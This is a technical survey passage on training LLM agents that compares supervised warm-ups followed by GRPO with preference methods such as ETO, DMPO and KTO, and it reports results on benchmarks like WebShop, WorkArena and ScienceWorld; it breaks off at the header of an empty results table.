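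The team trained 1,370 configurations that varied ten settings, such as the learning rate and the sampling temperature. Repeating each one with several random seeds would have taken too much compute, so they used the bootstrap. They drew a random sample of finished runs with replacement, noted the settings of the best run in it, and repeated this 1,000 times. The share of samples in which the best run used a given value estimates the probability that the value belongs to the best configuration. They weighted the draws so that values they had tried more often had no advantage.

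The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors for the student.

| Llama 3.1 8B | MiniWoB++, held-out goals | MiniWoB++, held-out tasks | WorkArena, held-out goals | WorkArena, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.5 ± 2.3 | 36.4 ± 2.4 | 8.3 ± 1.5 | 4.2 ± 1.2 |
| RL only | 43.5 ± 3.5 | 43.5 ± 3.5 | 8.0 ± 1.9 | 11.5 ± 2.3 |
| SFT only | 55.2 ± 2.5 | 56.7 ± 2.5 | 28.4 ± 2.0 | 26.4 ± 2.0 |
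| SFT then RL | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 63.3 ± 2.2 | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 28.8 ± 2.0 |
| 70B teacher | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

GRPO alone did not improve the student on WorkArena's training tasks. If the untrained student had solved every task 8.3% of the time, half of all groups of eight attempts would have contained both successes and failures, which GRPO can learn from. Its few successes therefore probably came from a handful of tasks. With the warm-up, the student matched its teacher on MiniWoB++.

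Switching to GRPO after the warm-up also saved compute. On MiniWoB++, supervised training alone needed about 11 exaFLOPs ($11\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) to reach its best score on held-out tasks. Runs that switched matched that score with about 6 exaFLOPs, 45% less. The team recommends switching early, but not immediately.

On WorkArena, success levelled off at around 40% after nine or ten epochs, and 14 of the 33 tasks were never solved. The team attributes this to the teacher's own weaknesses and the lack of reward. A warm-up helps little on tasks the teacher cannot demonstrate.

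The results have several limits. WorkArena has only seven held-out tasks, and adding GRPO to supervised training gained 2.4 points on them, less than the standard error of the difference (about 2.8). The standard errors also leave out most of the variation between training runs. For the compute comparison, the team matched a supervised run from the top 10% of trials with the average of the best two of ten GRPO trials, so a developer who can do only one run should expect less. The team also picked checkpoints by their score on held-out goals, which inflates those scores. SFT alone and SFT then RL ranked in the same order with a second pair of models, Qwen 2.5 72B and 7B, but the second stage there was rejection fine-tuning, which the team found more stable.

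The bootstrap also showed that several settings have different best values after a warm-up:

| Setting | No warm-up | After a long warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks of middling difficulty | Helps | Hurts |
| Showing the agent its error messages | Helps | No benefit |
| Subtracting the group's mean reward | Raw rewards work better | Helps |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Helps | Less useful |
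| Probability ratio and clipping | Hurt | Can stabilise training |
| Discount factor | Above 0.9 | About 0.5 |

The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the final reward by $\gamma^n$ for an action taken $n$ turns before the end. In a five-step task, the first action receives 66% of the reward at $\gamma=0.9$ and 6% at $\gamma=0.5$. The result for raw rewards may be related to the mixed-group problem, because a failure scored $-1$ in this study. Without subtracting the mean, even a group of eight failures produces a gradient that makes the attempted actions less likely.

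Other settings needed no adjustment. A sampling temperature of 0.25, a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ generally worked well, as did discarding groups with zero advantage. For the compute comparison, however, the team chose one set of values from all the runs together and used it for every switch point. This may have disadvantaged some checkpoints, especially the untrained model.

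### How early is too early

Yuan and Xie tested how much warm-up is enough. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku puzzles with six blank cells. The agent filled in one cell per turn, without written reasoning, and received a reward only for a completed puzzle. They saved checkpoints at 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of supervised training and started a new GRPO run from each, keeping the other settings fixed.

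They also tested three agents that saw different information. One saw the current board, another saw the original board and a list of its moves, and the third saw every board and move so far. When reinforcement learning started from the 21% checkpoint, the reward stayed at zero throughout for all three. From the 43% checkpoint, it rose for the two agents that could see the current board but not for the one that saw the original board and its moves. Even after the full warm-up, that agent never reached the reward that the current-board agent reached from the 43% checkpoint.

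A task with several steps should produce a threshold like this. If each move is correct with probability $q$, the agent completes all six with probability $q^6$. At $q=0.46$, it solves 1% of the puzzles, and at $q=0.82$ it solves 30%. The warm-up improves individual moves gradually, but over that range the share of mixed groups rises from almost none to almost all. Longer tasks need higher accuracy per step to get started. The 43% figure is specific to this model, puzzle and number of demonstrations.

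However, an agent with a low success rate can still learn. In Yuan and Xie's main experiments, the same model solved 0.2% of Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes onto targets) after a warm-up with the current board as input. At that rate, a batch of 128 tasks would contain at most about two mixed groups, yet GRPO raised the agent's success rate to 89.7%. The agent given only a list of moves started slightly higher, at 0.5%, but ended at 1.0%. The result seems to depend as much on what the agent can learn from its rare successes as on how many it has.

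These tasks are multi-turn, but they are small, fully visible puzzles with exact rules. Web agents face messier observations and usually write out their reasoning, so the threshold may be less sharp for them.

### Behaviours that need demonstrating

The average success rate can hide the need for a warm-up. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about whole books with at most 20,000 tokens in its context. The agent searches the book and saves notes. When its context fills up, it continues in a new window with only the question and those notes. Before training, the model wrote valid notes in about 6% of its trajectories. The warm-up used about 6,000 demonstrations, made by having GLM-5.3, a model about 100 times larger, add notes to its own correct trajectories after completing them.

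On 4,708 test questions, the agent scored 42.4% after supervised training alone, 57.5% after GRPO alone and 66.3% after both. The two GRPO runs started at nearly the same validation accuracy, but the warmed-up agent moved to a new window more than four times as often. The agent without the warm-up almost stopped making these moves within 20 training steps and never resumed, while the warmed-up agent stopped making only the unnecessary ones.

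Zhang and colleagues explain that the untrained model rarely produced a trajectory with good notes, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because they sampled 16 attempts per question and gave a bonus for valid notes. With valid notes in 6% of attempts, about 63% of these groups would contain at least one such attempt. Those early notes probably did little to improve the answer, so attempts that finished within one window did just as well. The demonstrations provided useful notes.

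Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, found a similar hidden difference in an agent that reads screenshots and operates live websites. They warmed up the student, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 412 successful trajectories from the 235-billion-parameter model in the same family. They kept only the shortest success for each task and limited the number of tasks per website. The average success rate over three benchmarks was 39.3% for the untrained model, 52.0% after the warm-up and 68.4% after GRPO.

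Yang and colleagues also ran GRPO directly from the untrained model. The two runs eventually earned similar training rewards, but the warmed-up agent stayed about 10 points ahead on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of long tasks on 136 websites. The gap was largest on the hard tasks, where GRPO added 22.3 points after the warm-up and only 2.3 without it. The untrained model already solved 32.0% of the benchmark, so its average score didn't show that GRPO would add little on the hard tasks. It probably had many mixed groups on the easy tasks and few on the hard ones.

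### Warm-ups with little or no benefit

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) introduces FactAgent, which searches Wikipedia, saves what it finds as structured facts and answers from them. Its developers warmed up Qwen2.5-7B on 600 of the model's own trajectories that had a correct answer and a valid format. The warm-up lowered its exact-match score over seven question-answering benchmarks from 34.9 to 32.3. After reinforcement learning, the warmed-up agent scored 49.5, while an agent trained without the warm-up scored 51.2.

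The warm-up made training more stable. Direct training sometimes collapsed, and the model then wrote garbled actions that the environment could not run. The developers never saw this after a warm-up. The 1.7-point gap in final scores is small and inconsistent, since the warmed-up agent did better on HotpotQA (46.2 against 44.6) but worse on TriviaQA (66.0 against 69.4). The evidence supports their conclusion that the warm-up did not improve the best achievable performance, but it does not establish that the warm-up reduced it.

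An expert's demonstrations can also fail to help. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary cloning with a warm-up called CAFT (critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning). In CAFT, the student attempts the training tasks, and an expert that can see the reference solutions checks every turn. When a turn is wrong, the expert explains the mistake and gives a better action. The mistake stays in the history, and the student learns to write the explanation followed by the better action. The student also trains on its own correct turns, at a tenth of the weight.

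One experiment compared behaviour cloning with CAFT as a warm-up for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, using Gemma 4 31B as the expert. Before reinforcement learning, the untrained model completed 47.8% of the tasks, the cloned one 53.3% and the CAFT one 60.3%. Each then received 300 steps of GRPO. The cloned start earned a higher training reward than the untrained start, but its success on held-out tasks fell back to the untrained start's level. The CAFT start finished about 5% ahead of both and took about 60 steps to match the untrained start's best result.

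Zeng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that cloning taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which GRPO then amplified because it used the same tasks. They describe the experiment as an initial investigation. It covers one model on one benchmark, with 60 evaluation tasks.

Cloning can make the agent worse. On WebShop, three student models that cloned the same expert succeeded 15.0–19.1% of the time, down from 24.3–43.1% before training. They had learned to keep searching as the expert did, but not when to stop and buy something.

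### What could reconcile the results

The table compares final scores for reinforcement learning with and without a warm-up, using the studies that report both. The measures differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Source and test | Warm-up data | Untrained | RL only | Warm-up then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, MiniWoB++ held-out tasks | 70B teacher | 36.4 | 43.5 | 63.3 |
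| The same, WorkArena held-out tasks | 70B teacher | 4.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, questions about books | Larger teacher, with added notes | 32.6 | 57.5 | 66.3 |
| *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation*, seven question sets | The model's own successes | 34.9 | 51.2 | 49.5 |

Warm-up seems to help more when the demonstrations contain something that the agent needs and would not have found by itself. The untrained success rate alone cannot explain the differences, because three of the agents started at between 32% and 37%, yet warm-up changed their results by about +20, +9 and −2 points. The web agent and the book reader learned from much stronger models. FactAgent's demonstrations showed only what it could already do, in a format it could already mostly produce. It also received rewards for individual steps, so it could learn even when every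 answer in a group was wrong.

A model's own successes can still be useful if formatting is the obstacle, as in Wang and colleagues' WebShop experiments.

The τ²-Bench results are harder to reconcile with the other findings. Overlap between the supervised and reinforcement learning tasks cannot fully explain them, because the ServiceNow team also used the same training tasks for both stages and still saw a large benefit on unfamiliar MiniWoB++ tasks. The size of the initial gain may matter too. Cloning added 20.3 points to the MiniWoB++ student's score on held-out tasks but only 5.5 points to the customer-service agent's, and 300 steps of GRPO could easily make up the smaller difference. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

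### Why the best supervised checkpoint can be a poor start

GRPO depends on how successes are spread across tasks, so the checkpoint with the highest average success rate after supervised training may not be the best one to start from. Suppose, hypothetically, that an earlier checkpoint solves every task 40% of the time, while a later one solves half of the tasks 95% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, for a higher average of 48%. With groups of eight attempts at the same task, 98% of the earlier checkpoint's groups contain both successes and failures, compared with only 21% of the later one's.

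Supervised training tends to make an agent's attempts less varied. Most histories in the training data come with only one demonstrated action, and the loss falls as that action's probability approaches 1, even if other actions would have worked equally well. If the agent's most likely first action has a probability of 0.5, eight attempts will all begin with it 0.4% of the time, compared with 43% of the time if its probability is 0.9. The attempts then explore fewer strategies, so they are more likely to succeed or fail together.

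In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, the student's entropy fell sharply at the start of supervised training and then declined slowly. The team suspects that this loss of variety is why the best reinforcement learning settings changed. The best sampling temperature was still fairly low, at 0.25, so more randomness is not always better. An agent needs variety among sensible actions, but a high temperature also adds mistakes.

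Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model that starts RL stronger can finish weaker. They ran GRPO from four versions of their 4B model: one untrained, one trained on about 400 trajectories for one epoch, one trained on the same data for three epochs, and one trained on 1,900 trajectories for three epochs. All three warm-ups beat the untrained start. The version trained on 1,900 trajectories began relatively strong but soon stopped improving, and it finished below the version trained on 400 for three epochs. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavier imitation made the model harder to change. But the larger set was also less carefully selected, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more imitation from that of data quality.

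The supervised score is still somewhat informative, since the CAFT start had the highest success rate both before and after GRPO. The score is most likely to mislead when a developer compares late checkpoints from one run, because small gains there may come from greater certainty on tasks the agent could already solve.

### Testing switch points

A developer can narrow down the candidates with little compute before starting any long run. The developer saves five or six checkpoints during supervised training and includes the untrained model as a candidate. Each candidate then attempts about 100 tasks that resemble the reinforcement learning tasks but were not in the demonstrations, with the same group size and temperature as GRPO will use. The share of mixed groups is the share of tasks solved at least once minus the share solved every time. If the agent needs a particular behaviour, such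 as taking notes, the developer should also record how often it appears.

As a rule of thumb, a checkpoint with fewer than 10% mixed groups is an inefficient place to start, because with groups of eight it needs more than 80 rollouts for each useful group. Of the remaining checkpoints, the ones worth testing are the earliest, the one with the highest success rate and one in between. If the untrained model also reaches 10%, it is worth testing too, because the demonstrations are unnecessary if it ends up performing as well as the warmed-up checkpoints.

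Each candidate should then get a short GRPO run, with the same total compute for every candidate, including the warm-up. The settings that depend on the length of the warm-up, especially the discount factor and the use of clipping, need at least a brief search for each candidate. Otherwise a checkpoint may come out ahead only because it suits the default values. Twenty steps were enough to reveal the loss of note-taking in MEMENTO, but in OpenWebRL the run with the larger warm-up looked good at first and then stopped improving. It is therefore worth checking both how well a candidate performs at the end of its short run and whether it is still improving.

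The comparison should use unfamiliar tasks and report the hard ones separately, because training reward did not show the differences in either OpenWebRL or the τ²-Bench experiment. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, a 50% success rate has a standard error of 5 points, so a 5-point gap between two candidates could easily be chance. Several attempts per task and at least two training seeds make the result more reliable. If two candidates still score too close to tell apart, the earlier checkpoint is the better default, because it needs less training and has probably lost less variety.

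## Following the warm-up with DPO

After a warm-up, DPO lets an agent learn from its own failed attempts without the complexity of online reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues were among the first to use it this way for LLM agents, in ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation). Most later work builds the preference pairs differently or adapts the loss to long trajectories. The experiments below all concern agents that take several actions, not mathematical reasoning.

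### ETO step by step

Song and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on WebShop and on two text simulators. In ScienceWorld the agent carries out school science experiments, and in ALFWorld it does household chores. The procedure has five steps:

1. Clone the expert trajectories for three epochs.
2. Let the cloned agent attempt every training task once, and record the environment's reward for each attempt.
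3. Compare each attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task. The one with the higher reward becomes $e_w$ and the other becomes $e_l$. If the rewards are equal, discard the pair.
4. Train with DPO for three epochs at a tenth of the cloning learning rate, using a frozen copy of the agent from step 2 as the reference model.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new agent.

Song and colleagues ran two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld. The method needs no new demonstrations, because the agent explores the same tasks it saw during behaviour cloning. The expert trajectory is usually the preferred one in a pair, but not always. Some WebShop demonstrations came from GPT-4 and were kept if they scored above 0.7, so the agent's trajectory can be preferred if it scores 1.0 on a task where the demonstration scored lower.

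ETO treats the whole losing trajectory as bad, even if the agent went wrong only at the end. Song and colleagues acknowledge this. They would prefer to find the first bad action and have the expert continue from there, but most environments do not reveal where the mistake was.

### One update in numbers

The two WebShop purchases of the hair growth treatment form a pair, with the one that scored 1.0 as $e_w$ and the one that scored 0.5 as $e_l$. The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, with margin $m = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$, where $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of $e_w$ and $e_l$ since the reference model.

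The log-probabilities in this table are invented, and $\beta=0.1$.

| | $\log\pi_\theta(e_w\mid u)$ | $\log\pi_\theta(e_l\mid u)$ | Margin $m$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update (same as the reference) | −12.0 | −8.0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After a helpful update | −11.5 | −9.5 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| After a harmful update | −12.5 | −10.5 | 0.2 | 0.598 |

Before the update, the agent and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$. Each action has a weight of magnitude $\beta(1-\sigma(m))=0.05$, positive in $e_w$ and negative in $e_l$. In the helpful case, $e_w$ has gained 0.5 and $e_l$ has lost 1.5, so $m=0.1\times(0.5+1.5)=0.2$ and the magnitude falls slightly to 0.045.

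The two purchases begin with the same reasoning and search. This shared turn cancels, so the update acts only on the text after the trajectories diverge. That text includes differences in how the reasoning is worded, which may have nothing to do with the mistake.

The margin measures change from the reference model, not which trajectory the agent now prefers. Before the update, the agent was about 55 times as likely to produce the losing trajectory as the winning one ($e^4$). After the update, it is still about seven times as likely ($e^2$). The agent needs more updates before it prefers the winning trajectory.

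In the harmful case, both trajectories have become less likely, and the winning one has only 61% of its earlier probability. The loss is still the same, because the formula uses only the difference between the two changes. The lost probability has gone to other trajectories, which may be worse than either. Supervised training cannot fail this way on its own examples, because its loss falls only when the demonstrated actions become more likely.

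### What ETO achieved

The table gives the average reward out of 100. "Seen" tasks resemble the training tasks, while "unseen" tasks are new variations, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water. Rejection fine-tuning here means cloning both the expert trajectories and the agent's own successful ones.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
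|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Cloning, then rejection fine-tuning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO came first on every test, while PPO mostly did worse than cloning, which Song and colleagues attribute to unstable optimisation. The comparison with rejection fine-tuning is more informative about DPO, because both methods train on the agent's own attempts but rejection fine-tuning uses only the successful ones. ETO's 10.7-point advantage on unseen ScienceWorld tasks suggests that the agent learned something from its failures that it would not have learned from more successes.

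Some of the gains come from only a few tasks. On WebShop, the share of fully correct purchases rose from 33.0% to 37.5%, which is nine more of the 200 test tasks. On ALFWorld, ETO solved 12 more of the 140 seen tasks and seven more of the 134 unseen ones.

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) independently repeated the behaviour cloning and ETO on the same model. ETO raised the average reward from 63.1 to 69.8 on WebShop, from 56.8 to 68.5 on seen ScienceWorld tasks and from 56.0 to 61.1 on unseen ones. The improvement is therefore reproducible, but this time it was largest on the seen tasks, so ETO's particular advantage on unseen tasks is less certain. The two teams' cloned agents also differed by more than 10 points on the seen tasks, which is as much as DPO added.

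ETO's scores are now out of date. They come from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and Wang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent, whose training ended with reinforcement learning, bought a fully correct product in 81.6% of WebShop episodes. ETO is still used as a baseline on newer models and harder tasks. Chen and Yuille re-ran it in *Agentic-DPO* (2026) on three sizes of Qwen3.5, with the same demonstrations and evaluation as the competing methods. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed on τ-bench retail, which simulates customer service for a shop.

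| Method | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

ETO clearly beat cloning on the two smaller models, but GRPO beat ETO at every size. On the largest model, ETO's results had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three seeds, so its average there is not very informative. Chen and Yuille attribute this spread to the use of full trajectories as pairs. Agentic-DPO compares single actions instead.

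### Why DPO needs a competent start

Song and colleagues also tested ETO on WebShop without any expert trajectories. The untrained model attempted each task at a temperature of 1.0, and they paired its better attempts with its worse ones. DPO on these pairs lowered the average reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Rejection fine-tuning instead raised it to 48.4, and running DPO afterwards raised it to 51.2.

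The harmful update in the worked example offers one explanation. DPO can lower its loss by making a bad trajectory much less likely, which shifts probability to whatever else the model tends to write. Those alternatives are mostly valid actions if the agent has been cloned, but many are malformed commands or aimless clicks if it is untrained. Rejection fine-tuning raises the probability of particular working trajectories, so the agent has sensible alternatives when DPO makes a bad trajectory less likely.

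The pairs were also poor. When a model averages 17.9 out of 100, the winner of a pair may have earned only a little partial credit. DPO uses the order of the rewards but not their size, so it favours an attempt with a reward of 0.2 over one with a reward of 0 just as strongly as a perfect purchase over a total failure. Song and colleagues' test therefore removed both the warm-up and the expert's winning trajectories.

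Chen and Yuille separated the effect of good winners from that of the warm-up by keeping the expert's actions as winners but skipping the warm-up. Good winners were not enough on their own. Accuracy on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, fell to 0.0% for both Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma3-4B, because the models stopped writing actions that the parser could read. The untrained Qwen model had scored 45.2%, so the training apparently destroyed a format that the model could already partly produce.

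DPO can leave even a warmed-up agent worse than supervised training alone would. Chen and Yuille normally add a supervised loss on the expert's action to the DPO loss. Without it, the 2B model scored 72.5%, compared with 90.9% for the full method and 83.4% for a supervised agent trained on the same augmented demonstrations. ETO improved its agent without such a loss, so the risk depends on the preference pairs and settings. A developer should still compare the DPO agent with its starting checkpoint before assuming that it has improved.

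The agent also needs to be competent at producing the kind of trajectory that the pairs favour. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), each preferred trajectory is a raw one edited to remove unnecessary steps while keeping the same final answer. DPO training diverged for an agent warmed up on raw trajectories when it used the largest set of pairs, 4,446 edits that kept only the critical path. With other edits, DPO substantially cut the agent's running cost, and accuracy was better preserved when the warm-up had already used the edited trajectories.

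### What makes a pair useful

The two trajectories in a pair should differ in a way that matters. ETO discards pairs with equal rewards, but this is a minimum, since purchases worth 0.9 and 1.0 may differ by a single attribute. Where no program can score the task, developers may use a language model as the judge, as *FinTrace* (2026) describes for agents that answer financial questions with live data tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each attempt by the supervised agent with a reference trajectory, in random order to avoid favouring whichever came first. The developers kept only pairs in which the judge preferred the reference. This removes doubtful labels, but also discards every case in which the agent found a better route than the reference.

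The losing trajectory should contain a mistake that the agent is likely to make. Shi and colleagues noticed their cloned agents sometimes repeating actions or writing meaningless words. A pair whose losing trajectory has these faults mostly teaches the agent not to write nonsense, which other training could fix more easily. When they removed these trajectories, the average reward from their own version of DPO rose from 66.6 to 70.1 on WebShop and from 61.9 to 72.4 on seen ScienceWorld tasks.

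To find plausible mistakes, Chen and Yuille sample four actions from the current agent at each step of an expert trajectory and discard any that the parser rejects or that amount to the expert's action. They use the remaining action that the agent gives the highest probability as the losing action. Sampling more than two to four actions brought little further benefit. They never execute the losing action, so they have no evidence that it would have failed. The method can therefore penalise a different but equally good action, although the results suggest that this did limited harm on their benchmarks.

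The agent's mistakes also become less useful for training over successive rounds. ETO improved the agent for two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but further rounds eventually made it worse. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent was worse than the behaviour-cloned one. Each round used new attempts but the same tasks and expert trajectories, and Song and colleagues conclude that the agent overfitted to the same contrasts. Later rounds probably also had fewer pairs, drawn from a narrower set of tasks, because a task drops out once the agent matches the expert's reward.

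Chen and Yuille found a similar pattern when they resampled the losing actions. Their 2B model improved over several rounds and then began to overfit, while the 9B model reached its best score after one. New attempts alone are therefore not enough to prevent overfitting, and a developer should evaluate the agent on held-out tasks after each round. New tasks would address the cause more directly. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes an online version for web agents, which resets the reference model to the latest agent before every update. ETO does the same at the start of each round. If the reference model came from several rounds earlier, the margin would still include changes the agent made in earlier rounds.

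### Noisy labels for single actions

A pair that isolates one bad action should be more informative than a pair of whole trajectories. Song and colleagues also tried pairs of this kind. They followed the expert's trajectory up to some turn, let the agent choose the next action and finish the task, and compared the final reward with the expert's. They then applied DPO only to the two actions at the turn where the trajectories diverged.

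With the usual settings, DPO reduced the average reward on WebShop from 63.1 after cloning to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and $\beta=0.5$ prevented this collapse, but the agent scored 62.8, slightly less than after cloning. Training on a mix of the two kinds of preference pairs gave 64.3, while training on whole-trajectory pairs alone gave 67.4.

Song and colleagues blame inaccurate labels. Each action was compared together with the continuation of whoever chose it, the agent or the expert. If the agent chose a good action but made a mistake three turns later, the good action was still penalised. At test time the cloned agent completed only a third of its purchases perfectly, so such labelling errors could have been common. A better estimate of an action's quality would average several continuations from the same point, as Xiong and colleagues do in IPR.

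*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by having the same agent finish both branches. Its simulated environments can return to any saved state. After the supervised agent completes a task, Yuan and colleagues select some of its decision points, restore the state at each one and sample alternative actions from the same agent. The agent then finishes every branch by always choosing its most likely next token, and a program checks the outcome. If one branch passes and another fails, the actions that began them become a preference pair.

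This comparison is fairer than ETO's step-level version because the difference between the branches starts with the action. The result still depends on the agent, since an action can lose because the agent cannot continue successfully from it, even if a stronger agent would have succeeded. This may be acceptable for training that particular agent.

### Correcting for length

Another weakness of whole-trajectory pairs is that long trajectories carry more weight, because the margin sums changes over all actions. Suppose DPO lowers the log-probability of every action in the losing trajectory by 0.2. At $\beta=0.1$, a losing trajectory with four actions contributes 0.08 to the margin, while one with 30 actions contributes 0.6. The loss can fall mainly because the agent has become slightly less likely to write each of those 30 actions, most of which may have been harmless.

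Shi and colleagues tested how the length of losing trajectories affects DPO, using Mistral-7B on ScienceWorld. They sorted noisy losing trajectories into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each. Ordinary DPO's performance fell quickly as the losing trajectories grew longer.

Their correction, DMPO (direct multi-turn preference optimisation), starts from a different penalty. The usual objective penalises the agent for choosing different actions from the reference model. DMPO penalises it for a different state–action occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each history and takes each action there, with later turns discounted by a factor $\gamma$. This yields a normalising constant that is the same at every step. The constant still appears once per action, so it does not cancel between trajectories of different lengths. Shi and colleagues therefore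 divide each trajectory's total reward by its discounted length. After these changes, the loss is the same as DPO's except that each action has a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n_w}\phi(t,n_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid h^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid h^w_t)}-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n_l}\phi(t,n_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid h^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid h^l_t)}\Big)\Big]$$

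$$\phi(t,n)=\frac{\gamma^{\,t-1}\,(1-\gamma^{\,n-t+1})}{1-\gamma^{\,n}}$$

Here $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of actions in the winning and losing trajectories. With $\gamma=0.9$, the actions of a four-action trajectory receive weights of 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21. Length still affects a trajectory's total weight, but less than under DPO, where a 30-action trajectory has 7.5 times the total weight of a four-action one. Under DMPO, the ratio is 3.7 with $\gamma=0.9$ and 1.2 with $\gamma=0.5$.

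The drawback is that late actions get little weight. In the hair treatment example, the mistake was the third and last action, which has a weight of 0.30 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.14 at $\gamma=0.5$. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that a small $\gamma$ worked best when the losing trajectories were noisy and a large one when they were clean. Ignoring late actions helps if they are mostly nonsense, but otherwise they may include the mistake the agent should learn from.

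DMPO's overall improvement was modest. With noisy losers, it beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, usually by less than 2.5 points, and lost by 4.1 points on seen ALFWorld tasks with Llama 2. With clean losers, it beat ETO by 3.9 points on seen ScienceWorld tasks but by less than a point on the other two tests. DMPO also has an extra setting to tune. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that no loss function can optimise the objective exactly in a changing multi-turn environment and describe theirs as a good approximation.

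Other methods make simpler adjustments. *When and What to Teach* averages the log-probabilities over turns, which removes the effect of length but gives every turn equal weight. Chen and Yuille divide $\beta$ by the square root of the number of tokens in the longer action. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists two more approaches for agents: SDPO compares only key segments of the interaction, and HPL compares groups of related actions. These methods also respond to a criticism of trajectory-level DPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) repeats this criticism, which is that one preference for a whole trajectory is coarse guidance for many separate decisions.

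### Learning from single labels

Developers do not always have two attempts at the same task. A deployed agent may answer each question once, and a user may say only whether the answer was right. KTO can learn from such labels. Write $\ell(e)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)}$ for how far an output has moved from the reference model, and $z$ for an estimate of the KL divergence between the two policies. With equal weight on good and bad outputs, the loss is

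$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}1-\sigma\big(\beta(\ell(e)-z)\big) & \text{if } e \text{ is good}\\[2pt] 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-\ell(e))\big) & \text{if } e \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

A good output should thus become more likely by more than the policy's typical movement, and a bad one should do the opposite.

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2024) used KTO in *AMOR* to adapt an agent that answers questions from a collection of documents. The agent works through fixed modules, which break up the question, judge whether a document is relevant, extract an answer from a passage and write the final answer. The warm-up used 50,000 examples from public question-answering datasets, one module at a time, so it needed no complete expert trajectories. The agent then answered questions in a new domain, and each module's output was labelled right or wrong, or corrected.

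Guan and colleagues compared these labels with ones based only on the final answer. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B. HotpotQA contains questions that take several Wikipedia articles to answer, and PubMedQA contains yes-or-no questions about medical research.

| Training | HotpotQA, exact match | PubMedQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 33.6 | 73.4 |
| KTO, labels from the final answer | 40.8 | 77.5 |
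| KTO, labels for each step | 45.8 | 81.1 |
| Supervised training on the outputs marked good for each step | 43.2 | 79.3 |

Labels from the final answer alone produced more than half of the total gain, and labels for each step added another 5.0 points on HotpotQA and 3.6 on PubMedQA. The bad examples helped too, since supervised training on only the good outputs scored 2.6 and 1.8 points lower than KTO with the same step labels. Final-answer labels improved the answers but not the search for evidence. The agent found 41.1% of the relevant HotpotQA passages after the warm-up, 40.2% after training on final-answer labels and 53.5% after training on step labels. The step labels were reliable because the datasets list the correct evidence, so a program could check whether a search query had found it. In a smaller test, an expert labelled the agent's work on 2,000 questions by hand, and exact match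 on HotpotQA rose to 50.8. Few agent tasks divide this cleanly into steps that a person or program can mark.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DEPO*, applied KTO to whole trajectories to make agents faster as well as more successful. After behaviour cloning, they trained on WebShop and BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". On WebShop, they counted a trajectory as good if it earned the full reward in fewer than seven steps, and as bad if it earned between 0.7 and 0.9 and took more than seven. They discarded trajectories that earned less than 0.7 as too poor to learn from. They also added a bonus to KTO for good trajectories, equal to one constant divided by the average number of tokens per step plus another constant divided by the number of steps.

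| Model and test | Cloning: success, tokens | KTO: success, tokens | DEPO: success, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
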